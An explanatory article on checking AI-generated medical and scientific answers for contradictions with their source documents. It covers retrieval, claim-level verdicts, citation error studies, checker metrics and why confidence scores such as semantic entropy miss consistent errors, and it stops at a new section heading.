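# Checking answers for contradictions with their sources in medical and scientific question answering

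## What it means for an answer to contradict its source

Contradiction checking compares a computer-written answer with the documents behind it to find statements that the documents rule out. The answers come from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce new text on request. Doctors, patients and researchers ask these models medical and scientific questions, and many systems built on them answer from documents such as clinical guidelines, drug leaflets and journal articles. A system should base its answer on its *source context*, the documents or passages that it receives or finds. An answer can cite that context and read well but still reverse its meaning.

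The *checker*, a model or set of models, judges one *claim* at a time. A claim is a self-contained factual statement from the answer that is small enough to judge alone. A check needs the source text, unlike a confidence score, which is the answering model's own numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

### How a system answers from documents

Most such systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common setup. Developers cut the source texts into chunks and turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. The system turns the question into an embedding too, finds the chunks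 nearest to it, and puts them in the model's prompt with the question. Because developers can replace old documents with new ones, the answer can draw on guidance published after the model's training ended.

Errors can enter at each step, starting with retrieval. Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether a passage is good evidence. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (2025) notes that a standard retriever asked whether lemon cures cancer may favour passages that merely contain both words, including misinformation. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured the problem on 200 queries, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Medical experts judged the top 16 passages a conventional pipeline retrieved for each query. Only 21.8% of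 the passages contained a fact needed for an adequate answer, and 31% of the queries got no such passage.

The two models in that study, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, then used the retrieved passages poorly. Fewer than half of the passages they cited were relevant. When retrieval missed a necessary fact, the models tended to omit it, even if they had included it when answering without documents. Experts judged 68.0% of GPT-4o's responses factual without RAG and 62.0% with it. About 3% of GPT-4o's statements that cited a relevant passage were still not factual, as were 6% of Llama's.

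Both models are now old. Kim and colleagues tested a better pipeline, which rewords queries and filters out irrelevant passages, and it beat the conventional one on all nine models they tried. But the two strongest models did no better with it than with no documents. For such models, the documents are mainly useful for letting a reader verify the answer, which works only if the answer agrees with them.

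Ordinary text generation does not guarantee that an answer agrees with its source. A model learns associations about drugs and diseases during training, and these shape each sentence along with the passages in the prompt. A citation does not show which of the two a sentence came from. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a retrieval-augmented model and found that it can cite a passage regardless of whether the statement came from it. Even when a citation points to the right document, the reader may still have to search for the part that bears on the claim, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that health professionals may not have time to do so.

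### Three verdicts on a claim

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Can patients with asthma safely use propranolol?" to show how a claim-by-claim check works. Propranolol is a beta-blocker, a class of drug that slows the heart. The passage and answer below are illustrative and don't come from a real drug label or system.

> **Source passage (illustrative).** Propranolol is a non-selective beta-blocker. Patients with asthma must not take it, because it can narrow the airways.

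> **Answer (illustrative).** Propranolol is a non-selective beta-blocker. People with mild asthma can take it safely. It also helps to prevent migraine.

The claim about the type of drug is *supported*, because it must be true if the passage is true. The claim about mild asthma is *contradicted*, because it must be false if the passage is true. The migraine claim is *not addressed*, because the passage could be true whether or not propranolol prevents migraine.

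The passage contradicts the claim without mentioning mild asthma, because its rule covers every patient with asthma, including those with mild asthma. A checker therefore has to compare meanings, because a search for a "not" that appears in only one of the texts would miss this case. Computer scientists call the general task *natural language inference* (NLI), which means deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Ji and colleagues use these three categories, labelling claims "entail", "contradict" or "neutral".

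Many benchmarks label both contradicted and unaddressed claims *unsupported*, which simplifies scoring but loses information. Ji and colleagues separate the two. They define an answer's faithfulness as the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, and its hallucination rate as the number of contradicted claims divided by the same total. The propranolol answer scores one third on both, and the migraine claim counts only towards the total. A further measure, the safety-critical error rate, is the share of contradicted claims among those that state a relation such as drug to disease or drug to side effect. Two claims in the example link propranolol to a disease and the passage contradicts one of them, so the rate would be one half.

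### Faithful and factual

A claim is *faithful* if it agrees with the source context, whether or not the source is right. It is *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains it. All four combinations occur:

| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The passage forbids propranolol in asthma, and the answer repeats the warning. | A faulty leaflet permits propranolol in asthma, and the answer repeats the permission. |
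| **Not faithful** | The answer adds that propranolol helps to prevent migraine, which is true but absent from the passage. | The answer permits propranolol in mild asthma, against the passage. |

A contradiction check sorts claims into the rows of this table but cannot directly determine which column they belong in. It will therefore pass the faulty leaflet's advice, and it may also flag a true claim.

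*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used medical questions to test the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results. It found that the overviews' accuracy was unrelated to how well their citations supported them. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well on physicians' marking schemes as those with citations. This may be because the model had learned from the same sources in training and could answer correctly without consulting them. The questions were longer than typical Google queries, which limits how far the result applies to everyday searches.

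Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions for the reader: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the person and the decision at hand. A contradiction check addresses only the second. A genuine trial in young men may fully support a claim and still be a poor basis for treating an elderly woman.

### Why a contradiction usually weighs more

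A contradiction is much stronger evidence of error than a lack of support in the source, because a claim that contradicts a correct source is false, while a claim the source doesn't address, like the one about migraine, may well be true. In medicine, contradictions also tend to be dangerous. Guidelines and drug labels contain many warnings, and a claim that reverses one encourages the patient to do what the warning forbids. Citing the passage adds to the danger because the advice then looks as if someone had checked it.

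Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, list recommending contraindicated drugs, those a patient's condition rules out, among the direct risks to patient safety. Of the 70 clinicians they surveyed, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The survey is small, and the paper's definition of "hallucination" covers incorrect, illogical and unsupported output, so the survey does not show that clinicians fear contradictions more than inventions.

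A contradiction is sometimes less harmful than an unsupported claim. An answer that gets the year of a trial wrong contradicts its source but probably harms nobody. Inventing a dose where the passage gives none can do serious harm, and a reader who checks the passage will find nothing there to correct it. If the source is wrong, a claim that contradicts it may be true.

The three verdicts do not cover omissions. If the answer had stopped after calling propranolol a non-selective beta-blocker, every claim in it would be supported, but the asthma patient would not see the warning. To catch such gaps, Ji and colleagues also compare the answer with a reference answer and mark claims that appear only in the reference as missing. This is possible on a benchmark but rarely in live use, where nobody has written a reference answer.

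### How often answers depart from their sources

Wu, Wu and colleagues (April 2025) reported the best-known measurement in medicine in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They built a pipeline called SourceCheckup and ran it on seven LLMs, with 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI described an earlier version, which generated questions like those people post on medical forums, collected each model's response and sources, split the response into statements and checked every statement against the sources. The LLM that did the checking agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

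Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and the sources contradicted some of them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported. This suggests that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the responses. If each statement had independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, a response with five statements would have been fully supported only 17% of the time, but slightly more than half of the responses were. The figures count contradicted statements together with those the sources didn't address, so they give only an upper limit on contradictions.

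Stronger models have since replaced the ones SourceCheckup tested, so its percentages are out of date, but the problem has persisted. Shin, Lee and colleagues had three 2026 models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search switched on, and compared all 8,050 references with the PubMed database. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that 11.5% of references were problematic for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outright fabrication made up only 0.6% of the errors. In 77% of the errors, a valid PubMed number led to an entirely different article, which a reader who only checked that the link worked would not notice.

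Both studies left the models to find their own sources. Misstatement is easier to isolate when a model is given a text and told to use only that text. Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG and for detecting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard that tests models this way. Each model receives more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, and is told to summarise each "using only the information in the given passage". Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles that the model declined to summarise.

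*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that, in the table of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing text they were given. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 5.6%, lower than any of the four, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

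These rates do not translate directly into medical risk. Medicine is one of ten subject areas in the collection. Each summary passes or fails as a whole, so the share of bad claims is probably much smaller than the share of bad summaries. The judge is also a model, and its mistakes affect the rates. The leaderboard is fairly good evidence that giving a model the text and telling it to stick to that text has not removed the problem. Vectara also found higher rates on longer and more complex articles, and much of the medical literature is long and complex.

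### How to score a checker

Checkers also make mistakes, which five measures describe. In the study of cardiology references, Shin and colleagues also tested an automated checker on 270 references that experts had already judged, 62 of them problematic. It caught 60 of the 62, and its published specificity implies that it wrongly flagged 3 of the 208 sound ones. The other values in the table follow from these counts.

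| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the checker's objections that are correct | 60/63 = 95.2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of bad items that the checker catches | 60/62 = 96.8% |
| Specificity | Share of sound items that the checker lets through | 205/208 = 98.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 97.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the experts beyond chance: (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) | (0.981 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.95 |

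Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. In the example, almost a quarter of the references were bad. If the same checker examined 10,000 claims and only one in a hundred was bad, it would raise about 97 correct objections and about 143 false ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 40%.

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the mix in this way, but it can hide the kind of mistake a checker makes. Hobbs and Hinson compared commercial models on a sample of 2,992 claims with human labels. One model accepted 89.5% of the supported claims and flagged 67.8% of the unsupported ones. Another accepted 79.7% and flagged 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies differ by about one percentage point, but the more lenient model missed about a third of the unsupported claims and the stricter one missed about a fifth.

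A complete check has four steps. Software splits the answer into claims, then finds the passages in the source context that bear on each one. The checker judges whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The system then acts on that judgment. It may raise a *flag*, which marks a claim that contradicts the source or lacks support in it, or it may *abstain*, which means withholding the answer or passing the question to a person.

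## What confidence scores measure and what they miss

A system can also abstain without comparing its answer with the source. It computes a confidence score for each answer and withholds those that score below a threshold. This is convenient because most scores need little beyond the answering model. But a confidence score reflects how strongly or consistently the model favours an answer, and it can be high even when the answer contradicts the source.

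### How systems compute confidence

The most basic score is *token probability*. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

> P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × … × P(token N given all earlier tokens)

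Each token's probability also depends on the prompt, which includes any retrieved passages. The product of these probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has a total probability of about 0.00004, whatever its content. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) describes the usual correction, which takes the Nth root of the product, where N is the number of tokens. Here that gives 0.99. Other versions give more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning.

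*Predictive entropy* uses several answers. The system samples B answers to the same prompt, letting chance decide among the likely tokens, and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

> predictive entropy = −(1/B) × Σ ln P(answer b)

High token-level entropy means that the sampled answers were individually improbable. This can happen even when they all mean the same thing, because there are many ways to word one idea. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that paraphrases of a correct answer raise token-level entropy without making the answer less reliable.

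*Semantic entropy* avoids this problem by counting meanings. An NLI model compares the sampled answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives the formula, where p(c) is the probability of cluster c, in the simplest case its share of the samples:

> semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from a very small model. Five sampled answers to a multiple-choice question were D, A, B, D and C, which form four clusters with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their semantic entropy is 1.922 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if all five answers had been different. The correct answer was B, but the model had answered D with a token entropy of zero, which indicates complete certainty. A simpler measure, *answer consistency*, is the share of samples that agree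 on an answer.

Two other scores rely on the model's judgment of its own answer. For *P(True)*, the system shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True". For *stated confidence*, the model writes a number, such as 90%. Stated confidence needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with any commercial model. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which covers medical image questions, calls it the most practical measure to deploy but says it is poorly calibrated without further training.

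A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence again in different words. The change in wording alone moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers.

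### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right. Of the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Suppose that a system answers 100 questions and gives only two different scores:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence when answers are grouped into bins by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of zero.

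*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example gives about 0.64, because nine wrong answers share the top score with 51 right ones.

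*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers instead of abstaining. If it answers only those with a confidence of 0.95, its coverage is 60% and its accuracy on them is 85%, compared with 77% when it answers every question. In *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers, coverage means how often that set contains the right answer. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this second sense. The user chooses a target coverage, such as 90%, and a larger set then indicates more uncertainty.

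Good calibration does not imply good ranking. If 77 of 100 answers were correct, a system that gave every answer a score of 0.77 would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and no threshold could separate its good answers from its bad ones. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that when a model's scores bunch together near its average accuracy, its ECE looks good even though the scores give no information about individual answers.

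### When ten samples agree on a contradiction

Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describe semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The system would abstain when its sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. It would not catch an answer that contradicts the source if the model gives that same answer every time.

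Take the earlier passage that forbids propranolol to patients with asthma. A system puts it in the prompt, asks whether someone with mild asthma can take the drug, and samples ten answers. All ten say "safe", while the source says, in effect, "contraindicated". There is one cluster with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. Other sets of ten samples would give these results:

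| Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Verdict on the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 "safe" | 0 bits | Contradicted |
| 10 "contraindicated" | 0 bits | Supported |
| 7 "contraindicated", 3 "safe" | 0.88 bits | Supported |

The worst and best answers get the same score, and the third row, where most samples are right, gets a worse score. The passage can influence the samples because it is in the prompt, but the calculation never compares the samples with the passage. A checker can find the contradiction using only the passage and one of the ten answers.

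Models do repeat errors in this way. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more answers. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all the samples had the same meaning. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions answered without documents.

| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
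|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since errors on which all samples agree have near-zero entropy. The other two rows are more informative because token probability and P(True) don't depend on agreement between samples, yet they also became much less useful. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that vary between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. They don't know the cause, but suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data may contribute.

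A second model can help because different models tend to make different errors of this kind. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. However, a second model used this way still relies on what it learned in training, and may be no more reliable on the guideline in question.

Models that reason at length before answering are right more often, but their wrong answers are more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else the same. Across five benchmarks and both sizes, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would match, so agreement between answers was less useful for detecting the errors that remained. On graduate-level science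 questions, this probability rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the smaller model. Reasoning also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

### How uncertainty should respond to documents

None of these tests gave the model a source. Soudani and colleagues proposed five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it answers the same question with documents in the prompt instead of from memory.

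| Axiom | The answer | The documents | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | Stays the same | Support it | Fall |
| 2. Negatively consistent | Stays the same | Contradict it | Rise |
| 3. Positively changed | Changes | Contradict the old answer and support the new one | Fall |
| 4. Negatively changed | Changes | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise |
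| 5. Neutrally consistent | Stays the same | Are unrelated to it | Stay about the same |

Axiom 4 would apply if a model correctly said from memory that propranolol is unsafe in asthma, then received the passage and switched to "safe". Axioms 3 and 4 follow from the premise that a wrong answer should always have more uncertainty than a right one. The other three rest on intuition. No axiom covers a changed answer when the documents contradict both versions.

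The axioms assume that the documents are correct and do not contradict each other on the question. If a faulty leaflet stated that propranolol was safe for people with asthma and led the model to change its answer to "safe", axiom 3 would require uncertainty to fall, even though the new answer is false.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty measures on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with 3,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge sets. None of the measures satisfied all five axioms. The failure on axiom 4 is the most relevant to contradictions. On one of the sets, they picked out the questions that Llama 2 had answered correctly from memory and incorrectly with documents. Its semantic entropy should have risen on these questions. With three ways of choosing the documents, it fell:

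| Documents in the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From a keyword search | 4.15 | 3.55 |
| From a search by meaning | 4.19 | 3.41 |
| Relevant documents chosen by hand | 4.83 | 3.69 |

All three drops were statistically significant. The values can't be compared with the bits in the earlier examples because the study used a different version of the formula. In this test, the researchers compared answers with a reference answer and assumed that the documents supported the right answer and contradicted the wrong one. They found the same failure when they used an NLI model to compare answers with the documents directly.

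These are averages, and individual cases varied. With the search by meaning, semantic entropy rose as it should in 29% to 55% of the axiom 4 cases, depending on the question set. The models are old, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still cites the study for the point that standard methods may not raise uncertainty when the evidence conflicts with the answer.

One likely reason is that almost any document makes a model's answers more uniform. On the same question set, Llama 2's average semantic entropy was 4.86 without documents, 4.37 with irrelevant ones and 3.19 with relevant ones. The irrelevant documents lowered the model's uncertainty without improving its accuracy.

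Soudani and colleagues then corrected each uncertainty score by multiplying it by a factor that depends on whether the answer changed and how well the documents support the old and new answers. In the best version, MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, measured the support. With the published weights, the factor is 0.30 if the documents fully support only the new answer, and 1.15 if they fully support only the old one. The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on all three question sets, from 0.675 to 0.759, from 0.734 to 0.798 and from 0.638 to 0.725. The factor depends mostly on the support for the new answer, so these gains are good evidence that comparing an answer with its source adds information that the confidence score lacks.

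### Confidence with correct, incorrect and mixed evidence

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested models on health questions under conditions that break both of Soudani's assumptions. They used HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no questions, each paired with one web document that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions. A model's confidence was the larger of the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The table shows averages over the six models.

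| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct document only | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect document only | 0.425 | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct one first | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect one first | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.168 |

With the correct document, the models were usually right, and low confidence was a fairly good sign of a wrong answer. With the incorrect document, accuracy fell by more than half and calibration error was eight times as high. The AUROC was 0.477, so wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than right ones. Abstaining on the least confident answers therefore lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

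A contradiction check would also have passed most of the wrong answers in the incorrect-only condition, because they agreed with the document in the prompt. The result shows that confidence cannot replace a reliable source, but it does not show that a contradiction check would have done better.

The two mixed conditions contain the same documents in opposite orders. Reversing the order changed an average of 18.6% of a model's answers, with a range of 11.4% to 25.2% across models. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first. The advantage was 19.3 percentage points for Phi-4 and 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, where it was not statistically significant.

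Confidence gave little warning of this instability. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with the correct document first and "no" with the incorrect document first, each with a probability that rounds to 1.000. Across all questions, adding the incorrect document to a prompt with the correct one lowered average confidence by only 0.048 or 0.060, depending on the order. Four of the six models were more confident when the correct document was placed before the incorrect one than when they saw the incorrect one alone, even though the two documents disagreed. Confidence does not measure whether documents conflict, and Han and colleagues suggest that it often follows whichever document dominates the answer.

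### A score that learns from confident errors

To improve abstention, Han and colleagues built what they call a conflict-aware score:

> score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

The risk is the estimated probability that the answer is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.7. With α set to 0.5, an answer with a confidence of 0.98 and a risk of 0.9 scores 0.04, while one with a confidence of 0.75 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.325. The system would answer the second question first, although the model is less confident in that answer.

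A simple statistical classifier estimates the risk from three measures of the model's certainty, along with embeddings of the question and documents. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and each evidence condition on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the new score added over ranking answers by confidence alone.

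| Target coverage | Incorrect document only | Both, incorrect one first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| 50% | +20.4 | +10.4 |
| 25% | +33.4 | +14.4 |

At the strictest setting, accuracy in the incorrect-only condition was 72.6% with the new score and 39.2% with confidence alone. However, the two methods answered different numbers of questions. Some models gave nearly identical confidence to so many answers that a threshold could not separate them, so at a target of 25% the confidence-only method answered 38.5% of the questions on average. This difference probably matters little in the incorrect-only condition, where the confidence-only method's accuracy was about 40% at every target, but it makes the gains with mixed evidence harder to judge. The test sets were also small, and a quarter of one set is only 46 questions.

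The "conflict-aware" classifier learns which kinds of question and document tend to go with confident errors. To do this, it needs examples of errors made under the same evidence condition (passages that are right, wrong or mixed), and in live use that condition is not known in advance. The name "conflict-aware" is an overstatement, because the classifier's inputs do not include the answer and so it cannot compare the answer with the source.

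Han and colleagues also trained a version of their classifier that did not need labelled errors. It predicted whether confidence had dropped by more than 0.3 from the correct-only condition, which they hoped would identify risky answers. On incorrect-only evidence, its AUROC was 0.460, below chance, compared with 0.718 for the main classifier. On mixed evidence with the incorrect document first, its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.655 for confidence alone.

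### Long scientific answers and frontier agents

Yes/no answers make confidence easy to compute, but many scientific questions need several steps of reasoning. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models to seven sets of questions, ranging from school science and arithmetic to graduate-level problems. They supplied no source documents, so the study concerns whether answers are factual, not whether they are faithful to a source.

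Most of the scores were poor guides to whether an answer was right. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, led many models to put nearly all the token probability on one option, whether or not it was right. P(True), which also uses token probabilities, had the same problem. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and, in instruction-tuned models, was unrelated to accuracy. Recalibration cannot repair scores like these, because they no longer rank right answers above wrong ones.

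Answer consistency was the exception. Across models and subjects, answers were more often right when more of the ten samples agreed. This result is compatible with the findings on self-consistent errors. If 95% of unanimous answers are correct, unanimity is a well-calibrated sign of reliability, but it cannot identify the 5% that are wrong. Müller and colleagues note that repeated errors would undermine the method, but they saw no sign that such errors were widespread in these tests.

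Meyer and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern. On 99 short trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. All three samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. The figures are imprecise because there were so few errors. The models, questions and number of samples also differ from those of Müller and colleagues, so each result could be right for its own setting. Developers would need to test a score on their own model and kind of question before relying on it.

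Stronger models are better calibrated on average, but not always. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Two models scored better than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

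In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models from six leading companies as agents that search a folder of documents for an answer. The 41 questions concerned finance and insurance, but the task resembles searching guidelines or trial reports. When the relevant documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones, the agents gave 167 wrong answers that included a numerical confidence score. The score was 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of these answers (72%) and below 50 for only 15.

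That share depends on the grading. The original software rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring reduced the number of wrong answers, and the share of them with a confidence of 80 or more fell to about 50%. The test also gave the agents no credit for abstaining, and none abstained.

The models differed considerably in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. In the same condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.4, and 81.4% of those answers were right under the original scoring. Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an average of 93.5 and 88.9% of answers right in the same range. When the folder held only the relevant documents, Claude Fable 5's confidence and accuracy in that range were almost equal.

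### When confidence is useful

Confidence scores rank errors usefully when the evidence is good. In Han's correct-only condition, the average AUROC was 0.813, and the best model reached 0.905. A clinic with carefully maintained guidelines and a retriever that reliably finds the right passage would be working under similar conditions, and could use confidence to decide which answers a clinician should read first.

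Comparisons of whole systems generally show the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight RAG methods on questions from health, science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The more accurate methods tended to be less uncertain, with a correlation of −0.76. This correlation uses averages for each method, so it does not show that confidence can identify a particular wrong answer. The pattern did not hold on every task. On the health questions, standard RAG raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but the average size of the prediction set barely changed, from 2.62 to 2.65 options.

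Meyer and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on contradicted claims. They had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims from memory, each with a confidence, and checked them against Wikipedia. The average confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, so the scores were informative, but one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90. The checker first labelled 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels after inspecting them by hand.

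A confidence score can also help when a source doesn't address a claim. A check of the earlier claim that propranolol helps prevent migraine returns only "not addressed", but a confidence score gives at least some indication of whether the model is guessing. This is a reason to use both signals, provided that high confidence never cancels a contradiction flag.

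## Splitting an answer into claims and finding the passages to check them against

A contradiction check starts by dividing the answer into claims, because a single verdict on a long answer can hide a dangerous error. Suppose an answer about propranolol makes ten statements. The source supports nine, but the tenth reverses the source's asthma warning. The answer would score 90%, yet a patient with asthma who followed it could be seriously harmed. Even if the whole answer were correctly marked "contradicted", the reader would not know from that verdict which statement was wrong.

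Models also tend to mark a whole multipart statement as supported when they find evidence for only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error when the software had not split the statement into separate claims.

The earlier propranolol answer splits into three claims:

1. Propranolol is a non-selective beta-blocker.
2. People with mild asthma can take propranolol safely.
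3. Propranolol helps to prevent migraine.

A language model usually does the splitting, following a prompt with instructions and examples. In the original answer, the second and third sentences call the drug "it". In the split claims, each "it" becomes "propranolol", because "It also helps to prevent migraine" is hard to search with or check without the drug's name.

### Keeping the meaning intact

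A claim also needs every word that limits its meaning. The sentences below are illustrative.

| Sentence in the answer | Careless claim | What the split lost |
|---|---|---|
| If patients have asthma, they must not take propranolol. | Patients must not take propranolol. | The condition |
| Neither propranolol nor timolol is safe in asthma. | Timolol is safe in asthma. | The negation |
| Patients should not stop propranolol suddenly. | Patients should not stop propranolol. | The manner |
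| The dose is 40 mg twice a day at first. | The dose is 40 mg. | The frequency and the stage of treatment |

The first row turns a true conditional statement into a false general one. The source passage rules out propranolol only for patients with asthma. It supports the original sentence but not the careless claim, so the checker would flag a correct answer. Losing a condition can also hide an error. If "People with mild asthma can take propranolol safely" becomes "People can take propranolol safely", the checker may match it to a passage about treating migraine and never compare it with the asthma warning.

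*MedScore* (2025) examined claims that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from medical answers written for patients. Some claims left out a condition, some referred vaguely to something outside the claim, and some added information that was not in the answer.

*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system from the drug company Novo Nordisk that writes each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object. In one example, the original sentence states that a protein called leukemia-associated Rho guanine nucleotide-exchange factor represses another protein, RhoA, in response to the activation of a third, SRC. The system produced two triples: Rho guanine nucleotide-exchange factor inhibits RhoA, and SRC activation induces Rho guanine nucleotide-exchange factor. The first triple drops the condition and names a whole family of proteins instead of one member. The second describes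 an effect that the sentence did not state. The paper presents the example as an ordinary extraction, which suggests that such changes are easy to overlook.

Answers to patients often mix general medicine with facts about the person. For example, "Because your asthma is mild, you can take propranolol" combines a fact about the patient (their asthma is mild) with a general claim (people with mild asthma can take propranolol). A drug label can contradict the general claim, but only the patient's record or the question can confirm the fact about the patient. If the two are checked as a single claim, the checker may find nothing in the label about this patient, return "not addressed", and miss the contradiction.

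Some sentences contain nothing to check. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that examples and hypothetical cases can unfairly lower a model's score if the software treats them as factual claims, and it uses a separate step to identify claims that evidence can confirm or refute.

### From FActScore to claims with qualifiers

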